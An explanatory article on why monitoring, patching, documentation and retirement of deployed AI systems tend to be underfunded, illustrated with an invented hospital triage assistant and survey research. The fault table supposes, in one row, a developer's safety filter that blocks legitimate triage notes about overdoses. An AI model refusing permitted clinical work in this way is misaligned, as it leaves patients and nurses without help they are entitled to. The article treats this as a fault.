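# Why upkeep of deployed AI systems is underfunded and what would change that

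## What does an AI system need after it is launched?

Upkeep is the work that keeps a released AI system reliable, safe and understood. It includes monitoring how the system behaves in real use, patching faults, and documenting what the system is, how it was tested, what has changed since and where it fails. Developers eventually withdraw most models, so upkeep also includes orderly retirement, which means moving users to an alternative before the withdrawal.

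Ordinary software needs all of this too. An AI system also has a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a training process has adjusted until the outputs fit a body of examples. Engineers can't check those numbers line by line as they would check code, and tests before launch cover only a small fraction of what users will later type. People who run these systems often complain that upkeep earns less money and credit than the launch of a new model, and judging that complaint requires some knowledge of what upkeep involves.

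### An invented hospital and its suppliers

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day. A nurse triages them, or sorts them by urgency, within minutes of arrival. In January the hospital gives its nurses an AI assistant for this task. The nurse types a short note, software adds the patient's age, pulse and blood pressure, and a language model returns an urgency level from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait) with a one-sentence explanation. The nurse accepts the level or overrides it.

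An AI company, the developer, trained the language model. A small medical-software firm, the vendor, rents access to that model and sells the assistant. The vendor itself wrote the prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with every note), some filters that catch unacceptable outputs, and the code that fetches readings from the patient record. The hospital is the deployer, the party that uses the system on real people, and built no part of it.

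One organisation can hold several of these roles. An institute inside Duke University's health system in North Carolina used rented OpenAI models to build Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 uses of Scout in eleven months. Noora Health, a non-profit that answers medical questions from Indian families over WhatsApp, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to build its own emergency triage, described in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026). Each organisation is both vendor and deployer, and both have published accounts of faults they found in their own systems.

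### Monitoring

Monitoring starts with a log. For every note, the assistant's software stores the text, the readings, the versions of the model and the prompt, the level returned, the time taken and what the nurse then did. Duke keeps a similar log, which records the response, its citations, its cost, the response time and any feedback each time a saved prompt is used. Yeh and colleagues say these records can later be used to re-test after a change of model and to find users whom a defect may have affected.

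Some checks on a log are easy to automate, such as counting errors and slow responses or raising an alarm when the blood-pressure field is empty. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) sorts what there is to watch into five layers: data preparation, the model's output, any chain of steps that an AI agent takes, the machines that run everything, and the workplace where people act on the result. If a pulse reading ends up in the temperature field, for example, the fault is in the data layer, even if the model is good.

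It is harder to establish whether the urgency level was right. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%, though the lowest under-triage figure may be partly due to a stricter definition of the error.

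The cheapest evidence of whether a system is right comes from nurses overriding it. Noora Health relies on these overrides, and its nurses marked as false alarms 17.8% of the messages that its current system flagged as emergencies. But nurses under time pressure make mistakes too, and Jagga and colleagues treat only their clinicians' labels as definitive. The hospital may also learn the right answer late or never. For example, a patient whom the assistant puts at level 4 may have a heart attack two days later in another town, and the hospital may not hear of it. So someone senior should reread a sample of old cases every month. A second language model can do a first pass, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking, drift monitoring and periodic re-validation for any such judge, so the judge needs upkeep too. Where a law requires a producer to collect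 evidence about a product after selling it, and to act on that evidence, the duty is called post-market monitoring.

In August the invented hospital replaces its intake form. Nurses used to type "crushing pain, spreading to left arm", but now they tick a box marked "chest discomfort". Because its inputs have changed, the same model starts to rate heart patients too low. This is drift, a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, that makes a fixed model less accurate. The change may look unimportant to a person. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark study of triage advice from language models, found that even strong models can change their recommendations when a patient's wording varies in clinically meaningless ways.

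The assistant still returns a number from 1 to 5 within two seconds, and the automated checks raise no alarm. Engineers call this a silent failure, meaning that the system runs normally and its output looks valid while its answers get worse. The overall error rate can hide the problem. Suppose that before August the assistant rated 5% of patients too low, or 10 of the 200 each day, and that 10 of the 200 have heart trouble. If the error rate for heart patients rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the daily number of errors goes from 10 to 11.5 and the overall rate from 5% to 5.75%. That increase looks like noise, so someone has to count heart patients separately to see that a very dangerous mistake has become four times as common among them.

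### Patching

In October a doctor notices the pattern and the hospital calls the vendor. The quickest fix is to change the prompt, for instance by telling the model to treat the ticked box as a possible heart problem until the readings suggest otherwise.

Duke made a repair of this kind in 2026. In April, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model occasionally misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The clinicians found it before any affected output had entered a patient's chart. The team instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that task and eventually in the instructions behind every use of Scout. The correction was in place by June.

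Most of the work in changing a prompt is testing. Any change may break answers that used to be right, so the vendor has to rerun its tests over the whole range of cases. Noora Health found this so burdensome that it rebuilt its system. The model now only picks out symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and a separate list of rules, which clinicians can edit, determines what counts as an emergency. In one test case, the system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167. The team traced the miss to a rule that covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and widened it. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the new system went live in June 2026, without changing the prompt.

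Other faults are in the code. In May 2026, Duke found that the part of Scout that searches the record could fail partway. Because the check for supporting evidence ran too early, the model could in principle then write an answer with no evidence. Engineers moved the check to just before the answer and added two automatic tests that run before every release. A vendor can also restore the previous version, called a rollback, which makes sense when the latest change caused the problem, or switch the assistant off for chest complaints until it has something better.

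Retraining is the most fundamental kind of upkeep because it changes the model's weights. It needs new examples with known right answers, followed by a full round of testing. A vendor that rents its model can usually only fine-tune it, and only if the developer offers that option. Fine-tuning is a lighter form of retraining done on the developer's platform. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-serve customers on 6 January 2027. Noora Health had the labelled data to try fine-tuning but declined, because the clinical policy would then be encoded in weights that its medical team could not read or edit.

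In a hurry, the invented vendor adds one line of code that raises the urgency by one level whenever the note contains the word "chest". The line works, but it also moves every patient with a chest cold up the queue, and whoever next changes the form or the model will have to know it exists. Such a shortcut creates technical debt, the future maintenance cost of building something quickly now. Deferred maintenance is upkeep that someone has put off past its due date, which usually makes it more expensive later. The hospital has deferred maintenance too, because it has skipped its monthly case review since November.

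### Documentation

By the first winter, the assistant has a new prompt, a special rule about chests and a different intake form, none of which appear in the documents that came with it. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, how the developer tested it, how well it did and where it does badly. A system card is usually longer, accompanies a release and covers safety tests and safeguards in more detail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes both, and added an addendum to its Claude 3 model card when it released the 3.5 models.

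Cards go stale because they describe a model as it was at release. The hospital uses a model plus a prompt, filters, code and a form, and any of these may change in a given month. It needs its own record of each change, with the date, the reason and the tests run, and of the kinds of patient for whom the assistant does badly. Keeping such records up to date is an unsolved problem for many practitioners, judging by the workshops summarised for the US standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Without a record, an engineer who finds the "chest" line a year later cannot tell whether it is safe to delete.

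### Where the model runs

How much of this work a hospital can do itself depends on where the model runs. If a buyer installs a fixed model on its own machines, the model stays the same until the buyer replaces it. This prevents unexpected changes from outside, but it also means that faults remain until the buyer installs a repair.

A hosted model runs on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. The invented assistant works this way. The developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once, but can just as easily change something a customer relied on. Customers protect themselves by version pinning, which means calling one fixed, dated version of a model so that its behaviour does not change without notice. OpenAI recommends pinning the version used in production applications and running a set of tests whenever that version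 changes.

Pinning a model version does not guarantee identical behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model ID never change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can, which sometimes produces small differences in behaviour. Some older Claude models also have a short name that points to the newest dated version, so a customer who uses the short name has not pinned a version.

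The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Day to day, a hospital that runs its own copy is in much the same position as the owner of any other fixed model. But if the developer discovers a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it does not know who has copies and cannot recall them.

### Deprecation and retirement

In September of the second year, the developer announces that it will retire the assistant's model in November. This announcement is called deprecation. The model runs as before until its retirement date, when it stops working. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a recommended replacement for each deprecated model and usually a retirement date, after which requests to the old model return a "not found" error. Notice periods vary by developer.

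The vendor now has two months of unplanned work. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. For the assistant, that means running several hundred old notes with known outcomes through the replacement. The new model may rate feverish children differently even if it is better overall. The vendor must also rewrite the prompt, which it tuned to the old model's behaviour, and retest the "chest" line, which everyone may have forgotten. It now has to deal with the technical debt from the previous autumn. Fine-tuning would not have helped, because OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models they are based on. Testing tools can be withdrawn too, and OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, its tool for this kind of testing.

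A vendor may also withdraw a model on a different date from the developer. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but GitHub (2026) had announced that it would drop the model from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September. Other vendors pass on the developer's notice. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned the automation company's customers to replace two older Claude models in their workflows, which would otherwise fail after that date.

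The hospital also has work to do. It has to show nurses where the new version behaves differently, keep the old logs in case a patient complains, and have a paper procedure ready for the day of the change. If it stops using the assistant, it must also cut off the vendor's access to patient records.

### Who sees a fault, who can fix it and who suffers

The table sets out two faults from the hospital's first year and two more that it could easily have met.

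| Fault | Who can see it | Who can fix it | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new form hides the detail of chest pain | The hospital, if it compares levels with later diagnoses | The hospital (the form) or the vendor (the prompt) | Heart patients |
| The "chest" line sends colds up the queue | Nurses | The vendor | Everyone else in the waiting room |
| The model underrates pain when the patient describes it in a second language | The vendor, by pooling cases from many hospitals | The developer, and in part the vendor | Patients who speak little English |
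| The developer's new safety filter blocks notes about overdoses | Nurses, at once | The developer | Overdose patients, and the nurses who must triage them unaided |

The hospital knows what happened to its patients but cannot inspect the model. The developer, which can change the model, never learns about those outcomes, and the vendor has partial information about both the patients and the model. Noora Health was able to name an owner for each kind of error because its clinicians and machine-learning team work on one project. Clinicians were responsible for missing rules, and the two groups shared responsibility for misread symptoms. The invented hospital has to get the same result from two other companies, and it has no contract with one of them.

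Suppose a proper review of the heart cases would take an engineer two weeks. The vendor would pay for that time, while most of the benefit would go to patients who have no say in whether the review happens. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker.

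## Is upkeep underfunded, and how can anyone tell?

The externality in the heart-case review is a reason to expect too little upkeep. It doesn't show that any real system gets too little, because a check that nobody runs may not be worth its price. Judging whether a system's upkeep is underfunded takes a definition of "too little", which is fairly easy to give, and numbers to apply it, most of which are missing. At most, the evidence shows that upkeep is probably underfunded in many places, by an unknown amount.

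### A definition and an invented example

Upkeep is underfunded when spending another dollar on it would prevent more than a dollar of harm in total, including harm to people who have no dealings with the firm that pays.

Suppose the vendor of the triage assistant spends m million dollars a year on upkeep, and the expected harm from the assistant's faults is 6e^(-2m) million dollars a year, totaled across patients, hospitals and the vendor. The amounts and the shape of the curve are invented. Without upkeep, the expected harm is $6 million a year. Each additional $350,000 or so of annual upkeep halves the remaining harm, so the first fixes prevent the most harm.

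The total cost to society is m + 6e^(-2m), and the best m minimizes it. The next dollar spent on upkeep prevents 12e^(-2m) dollars of harm, which is the steepness of the harm curve. The first dollar prevents $12 of harm, and the return falls to $1 when e^(2m) = 12, which gives m = ½ ln 12, or about 1.24. A vendor is underfunding upkeep if it spends less than $1.24 million a year and wasting money if it spends more.

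Now suppose the vendor bears only a quarter of the harm, through refunds and lost customers. Its own gain from the next dollar is 3e^(-2m), so it stops spending when that gain falls to $1, at m = ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. Another dollar at that point would prevent $4 of harm, $3 of which would have fallen on other people. If the vendor bears less than a twelfth of the harm, even the first dollar saves it less than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

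| Who chooses (amounts in millions of dollars) | Upkeep | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | 1.24 | 0.50 | 1.74 |
| A vendor that bears a quarter of it | 0.55 | 2.00 | 2.55 |
| A vendor that bears less than a twelfth | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

At the best level of spending, $500,000 of harm remains, because preventing it would cost more than the harm itself. So even a long list of AI failures does not prove underfunding. A firm that does no upkeep is stronger evidence, because on this curve zero is the right amount only if the harm without upkeep would be under $500,000 a year. The harm from a tool that helps decide who sees a doctor first could easily exceed that.

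### The case for spending little

The serious argument for low spending is that models are soon replaced. If the developer will replace the assistant's model in six months, its faults have half as long to do harm. The harm term halves to 3e^(-2m), and the best level of upkeep falls from 1.24 to ½ ln 6, or about 0.90. A vendor that expects a better model by the summer may be right to leave a minor fault unfixed.

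But this argument assumes that the vendor pays for upkeep at the start, as with a code fix, and that the work stops being useful when the model is retired. For a monthly review of old cases, halving the model's life to six months halves both the total cost and the harm the review can prevent, so the best monthly budget doesn't change. Some faults also remain after the model is replaced. The hospital's new intake form would cause errors in the replacement too, and the vendor can test the replacement on old notes only if someone collected them while the old model was running.

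A short life also doesn't close the gap between the upkeep the vendor chooses and the best level. A vendor that bears a quarter of the harm would cut its upkeep from about 0.55 to 0.20 when it learned of the replacement, but it would still spend $690,000 too little, exactly as before.

### Budgets

Applying the formula to a real system requires knowing what its owner spends on upkeep, how much harm the system would do without upkeep, how fast upkeep reduces that harm, and how much of the harm the owner bears.

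Spending should be the easiest of these to find. *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), a press release from the market-research firm Black Book Research on a survey of 182 hospital leaders, reports that the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT, quality and safety on AI governance and safety. But that category can include approving new tools as well as maintaining old ones, so the figure does not separate upkeep from new development. The percentage alone also does not show underfunding, because 4.2% may be too much for a hospital with one scheduling tool and far too little for one that uses AI to detect sepsis.

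Better studies exist, but they count upkeep activities rather than dollars. They can show where no upkeep is done, which is where underfunding is most likely under the definition.

### Hospitals that test their models

The best numbers come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of US hospitals. It covers predictive AI, which is software that scores or classifies people, for example by their risk of being readmitted. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient-record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

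*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey also asked about local evaluation of these models. Local evaluation means testing a model on data from the hospital or its own health system instead of relying on the supplier's tests.

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
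|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | No question that year | 58% | 79% | 18% |

More hospitals now test most of their models, mainly because hospitals that already tested some extended the practice. The share that tested at least some models for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%. Even so, about 42% of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 did not report monitoring most of it after installation.

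Only about 3% of hospitals said that they did no monitoring, if the "don't know" answers are part of the total, as the notes to the figures suggest. Almost one in five did not know, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Those hospitals may have had no monitoring, or another department may have been doing it, since 66% of hospitals gave responsibility for evaluation to a special committee and only 41% gave it to IT staff. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found from the same surveys that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The jump may partly reflect how respondents read the question, but a hospital that doesn't know who made a model will have trouble getting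 it repaired.

These percentages probably overstate how well hospitals check their software. They are self-reported, and a hospital that ran one check in the week after installation could give the same answer as one that rereads cases every month. Only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024, and Huang and colleagues report that those that didn't were more often small, rural and independent. Both research teams weighted the answers to compensate, but weighting corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. Hospitals without enough staff to fill in the survey may also lack the staff to test their software.

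Money does seem to affect whether hospitals test their models. A January 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, close to the 2023 figures above. Hospitals with high operating margins tested more, as did members of larger health systems and hospitals that had built their own models. The study's lead researcher, Paige Nong, and her team suggested several reasons why a hospital might not test, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, a belief that nobody requires it, and underestimating the harm (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 2025).

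A wrong prediction harms a patient as much in a poor hospital as in a rich one, so if richer hospitals are right to test, many poorer ones are probably testing too little. This may not hold for small hospitals, because a test costs about the same for 40 beds as for 400 but protects fewer patients. For those hospitals, it may be cheaper for the vendor or a group of hospitals to do the testing.

It is also unclear which models go untested. Hospitals use predictive AI for billing and scheduling as well as for predicting which patients will deteriorate, and an unmonitored billing tool may do little harm. The 2024 figures on testing also cover only predictive models, and they date from before most hospitals had anything like the triage assistant. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used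 generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024, and that hospitals with any AI had put it to nine different uses on average.

### Engineers who monitor

Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine-learning systems, and 23% said they did not monitor systems in production. The 77% who said they did include people who check by hand (19% of all respondents) and people who rely on users to report problems (9%), and users are unlikely to report a silent failure they can't recognise.

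The sample is small and unusual. The researchers recruited 63 participants through social media, mostly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. People who agree to answer questions about monitoring may care about it more than their colleagues do. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues gave the bleaker result that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results could be true, because an engineer who monitors only one model out of ten still counts as someone who monitors.

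Three-quarters of the people who monitored had run into faults in production, compared with roughly half of those who didn't monitor. Monitoring is unlikely to cause faults, so either it reveals faults that others miss or people start monitoring after something goes wrong. The survey cannot separate these explanations. About 40% of respondents said finding and fixing a fault took three days or longer. In three days, the invented hospital would see 600 emergency patients.

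When asked what made monitoring difficult, respondents most often described the extra work and expense of learning the tools, labelling data, storing logs and dealing with false alarms. This came up in 40% of answers, but only about 31 people answered the question. The researchers also noticed that engineers still struggled with drift, although tools for detecting it have existed for years. They could not tell whether the obstacle was cost, immature tools or people not knowing about them. Only the first of these is plainly a matter of funding.

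### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Whether upkeep is underfunded also depends on what another dollar of it would achieve, and the literature on this is weak. For their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues screened almost 7,000 academic papers, web pages and technical documents and kept 94 that dealt with monitoring in real production systems. Of these, 78 presented a method or tool, but only nine evaluated it in live production. Another 24 tested it on stored data or in controlled conditions, and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

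Most of those 45 were vendors' web pages. One vendor advertises that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These figures don't help in deciding whether upkeep is underfunded, because they don't show that the product caught any fault that would otherwise have hurt someone.

The proper evaluations are also limited because they mostly measure technical performance, such as how accurately a tool detects a known fault or how quickly it runs, and rarely measure what happened to the people who depended on the system. Software already detects problems well. According to the review, tools largely automate detection and alerts, while people still do much of the work of finding the cause and deciding how to respond. Even a drift alarm that goes off within a minute doesn't help if no engineer has time to investigate it.

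A sceptic could fairly use this to argue against more spending. If monitoring as firms now practise it prevents little harm, spending more on it may not be worth the money, and the remedy would be better monitoring or more repair work. The review gives this some support, since thirty of its sources mention unclear responsibilities and missing skills, and only eight mention the cost of monitoring. But many of the sources are product pages and papers promoting a tool, and their writers have little reason to dwell on its cost. Responsibilities also tend to stay unclear when nobody has a budget for them.

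### What developers disclose after release

The size of the harm is just as hard to measure. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of Partnership on AI, a non-profit, read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to examine what 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) publish about their models' effects. They found that the public knows more than ever about how people use these models and how the models might affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are (Smith 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Several leading developers are working out what to share, and the others are slow to follow.

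*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators, each met by disclosing a particular kind of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Usage after release and its effects were among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power.

The real decline is smaller than the fall from 58 to 41. Between the two editions, the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Public documentation can therefore shrink as well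 as go out of date. It also lacks standard formats. Rao and colleagues cite work that attributes the absence of common procedures for reporting AI flaws partly to nonstandard model cards.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that developers document more when their customers want it, although three companies are a small sample. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics.

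A company could monitor its models carefully and publish nothing about it, so low disclosure does not prove poor upkeep. But in October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded from examples withheld from the public version of its review that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Incentives, cost and staff

Nobody has measured how much of the harm falls on whoever pays for upkeep, but people in the field have described what they gain and lose by monitoring. In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 experts from universities and industry. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments, together with passages from 87 papers, for NIST AI 800-4, a report that NIST published in March 2026.

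They divide monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether the service runs consistently on its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good.
- **Security:** whether it can withstand attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
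- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects on people are beneficial.

A hospital that checks accuracy has dealt with part of the first category. Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that research has neglected the subject.

On incentives, the comments fit the invented vendor well. One participant said that developers need customers to support monitoring before they build it, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. Others saw few requirements or incentives for developers and deployers to worry about harm to people, and few for anyone to report incidents. Some information would be useful to the public but embarrassing to the company that holds it. Competition makes this worse. Participants complained of a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes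 are dangerous, and the report cites earlier work by Pratt and Tanjaya on a race to the bottom as companies compete for market share and users' attention. (Why staff inside a company neglect upkeep is a separate question.)

Some participants also said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, especially if a person has to review the outputs or check an AI agent's work on a long task. One participant described bureaucratic delays, including waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and an organisation without them may not know which problems to look for and may become overconfident as a result. Several of the papers also report this hiring difficulty, one of them at federal agencies.

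This testimony is good evidence that the incentives in the example exist, but not of how strong they are. NIST asked participants for gaps, barriers and open questions, so it was bound to collect complaints, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably want more monitoring. The comments are also anonymous, so readers can't tell whether developers or their customers complained about cost.

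One participant thought that either monitoring has to become cheap enough to be practical or companies have to accept paying more for it. The example of the invented vendor shows why cheaper monitoring could help even if nobody's incentives change. Suppose better tools make each dollar of upkeep go twice as far, so that the harm becomes 6e^(-4m). The first dollar now prevents $24 of harm instead of $12, so a vendor will start to spend once it bears a twenty-fourth of the harm instead of a twelfth.

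## Why do deployed models need so much work to stay reliable?

Much of the cost of upkeep comes from the structure of machine-learning systems, so cheaper monitoring would help but could not remove it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) observed that such systems are fairly quick and cheap to build and deploy but difficult and expensive to maintain. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992, and argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus a set of their own.

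### Why small changes spread

Programmers divide ordinary software into parts with firm boundaries so that they can rewrite one part without disturbing the rest. Machine learning weakens those boundaries because the system's behaviour depends on data that come from many places. Suppose the invented hospital also has a small model, trained on its own records, that forecasts how many emergency patients will need a bed. Its inputs are each patient's age, pulse and blood pressure, along with the urgency level assigned by the triage assistant.

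Pulse and blood pressure carry some of the same information, so the bed model relies partly on each. If the hospital buys cuffs that give noisier blood-pressure readings and then retrains the model, the model will rely more on pulse, and its forecasts will change even for patients whose readings are the same as before. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Entanglement can make even an improvement harmful. For example, the vendor's line of code about the word "chest" corrects one particular model's mistake. If the developer releases a model that already rates chest pain properly, that line will push those patients a level too high.

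The vendor doesn't know that the hospital's bed model uses the assistant's urgency levels. Someone at the hospital found them in a log and started using them, which made the bed model an undeclared consumer of the assistant's output. When the vendor adds the "chest" line, the bed forecast rises and the hospital calls in extra staff for people with colds. The vendor's tests can't catch this because they cover only the vendor's own product.

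Models also come to depend on errors in their data. If the old cuffs read ten points too high, the bed model learned from the inflated numbers, and repairing the cuffs will make its forecasts worse. Programmers have tools that trace which code relies on which other code, but Sculley and colleagues found far fewer that do this for data. In one of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a model input. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model goes wrong because it still relied on them for some products. In *Developing AI Products Part 5*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes the same problem in a system for building sites, where one model finds people in a picture and another checks them for hard hats. Installing a better person-finder changes the second model's input and may make the whole system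 worse.

One system can also affect another through the world, without sending it any data. Suppose the bed model forecasts a quiet week and the hospital schedules fewer nurses. The nurses are rushed and write shorter notes, and the assistant, using those notes, rates more patients as able to wait. The bed model reads those ratings and forecasts another quiet week. This is a hidden feedback loop, and it is hard to find because each system works as designed when an engineer tests it alone.

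A model's settings also need upkeep. An engineer who retrains the bed model has to know that the cuffs were broken from 14 to 17 September and that notes from before August came from a different form. If she forgets, the training runs normally but produces a slightly worse model. Sculley and colleagues call the accumulation of such exceptions configuration debt, and say that in a mature system the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code. They also warn about old experiments left in the code. Their example is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of such obsolete code.

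All this is based on the accounts of experienced engineers. Sculley and colleagues did not measure what any of these problems cost, and they acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric.

### Shortcuts that programmers admit to

Later researchers counted comments in which programmers admit that a piece of code is a stopgap. Bhatia and colleagues found such comments to be twice as common in machine-learning projects as in other software. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, later repeated the comparison on 159 projects of each kind and added 159 projects built around language models. Such comments made up 3.95% of all comments in the language-model projects, 4.10% in older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in other software. By this measure, AI software carries only about a quarter more technical debt than other software.

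Deployment and monitoring, where upkeep happens, accounted for 30% of the debt, more than any other stage, although that category includes work on making models run faster. Only 4.2% of the files with comments admitting debt had ever had the first of those comments removed. The figure was the same for ordinary software, so the persistence of early shortcuts is not unique to AI.

These counts are rough. Two of the researchers read 377 comments that their software had flagged in the language-model projects and found that in 44% of them the programmer was not admitting any debt. The counts also miss shortcuts that programmers take without leaving a comment, as many do and as the invented vendor did.

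Many of the comments concern things the programmer doesn't control. One reads "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library that other people maintain. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) read 998 comments in which programmers admitted technical debt in code that calls language models. They assigned about 18% to causes specific to such models. Prompts were the largest of these causes, with 66 comments, including a note to fix cases where the prompt grows too long. The other 82% would be familiar to any programmer. However, the code dates from January 2024 or earlier, when few companies were using AI agents.

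### Drift

The world around a deployed system changes even if nobody touches the system. Let x be an input, such as a triage note with its readings, and y the right answer, here the urgency level the patient really needs. A model's accuracy in use depends on how often each x occurs, P(x), and on which y goes with it, P(y | x), and either can change without the other.

Suppose the assistant misjudges 2% of patients under 65 and 10% of older ones, and a fifth of patients are older. Its error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If a heatwave then raises the share of older patients to half, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. Engineers call this change in the mix of patients data drift, and it raises the error rate even though the assistant is as accurate as before within each age group.

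Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Ng's example is a model that predicts house prices from floor area and becomes less accurate as inflation raises the price of every house. In the hospital, "child, fever, rash" might usually mean a harmless virus, so level 4 is right. If measles returns to the city, the same words should get a more urgent level.

The hospital's new intake form caused both kinds of drift. The ticked box was a new input, and "chest discomfort", which nurses might once have used only for mild complaints, now also covered crushing pain.

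A program can spot data drift within days by comparing this week's inputs with last month's. That comparison can miss concept drift, because the correct answers can change while the inputs look the same. To catch it, someone has to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, which arrive late or not at all.

Mistakes accumulate during the delay. The hospital sees ten heart patients a day, and the new form has raised the assistant's error rate on them from 5% to 20%. If the hospital learned every patient's outcome after 30 days, it would find 14 mistakes among the 70 patients from the first bad week, instead of the usual three or four. Anyone counting would notice on about day 37, after the assistant had rated about 55 extra patients too low. If the hospital learns only one outcome in ten, it needs ten weeks of patients to collect 70 outcomes, so it notices on about day 100, after 150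 extra mistakes.

The outcomes it does learn are also a biased sample. Patients with an urgent rating get blood tests and a heart trace, while those with a low rating may go home without either, so the most dangerous mistakes are the least likely to enter the record. If the vendor later trains a model on that record, the model will learn that those patients were fine.

Sculley and colleagues suggest a simple check that compares how often a model predicts each answer with how often that answer actually occurs. They call it surprisingly useful, but point out that a model could pass by always predicting the average. The check also requires observed outcomes.

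### How fast models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how quickly models get worse without retraining. They took 32 sets of dated records covering the weather in Basel, waits at four outpatient clinics, delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They chose records with no abrupt changes and combined each set with four standard types of model, making 128 pairs. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it immediately and again after a random delay, and divided the later error by the earlier one.

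Vela and colleagues found that models got worse with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs they tested. Some declined slowly, and others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one set of weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. They concluded that changes in the data alone can't explain why models get worse, and that the choice of model matters greatly.

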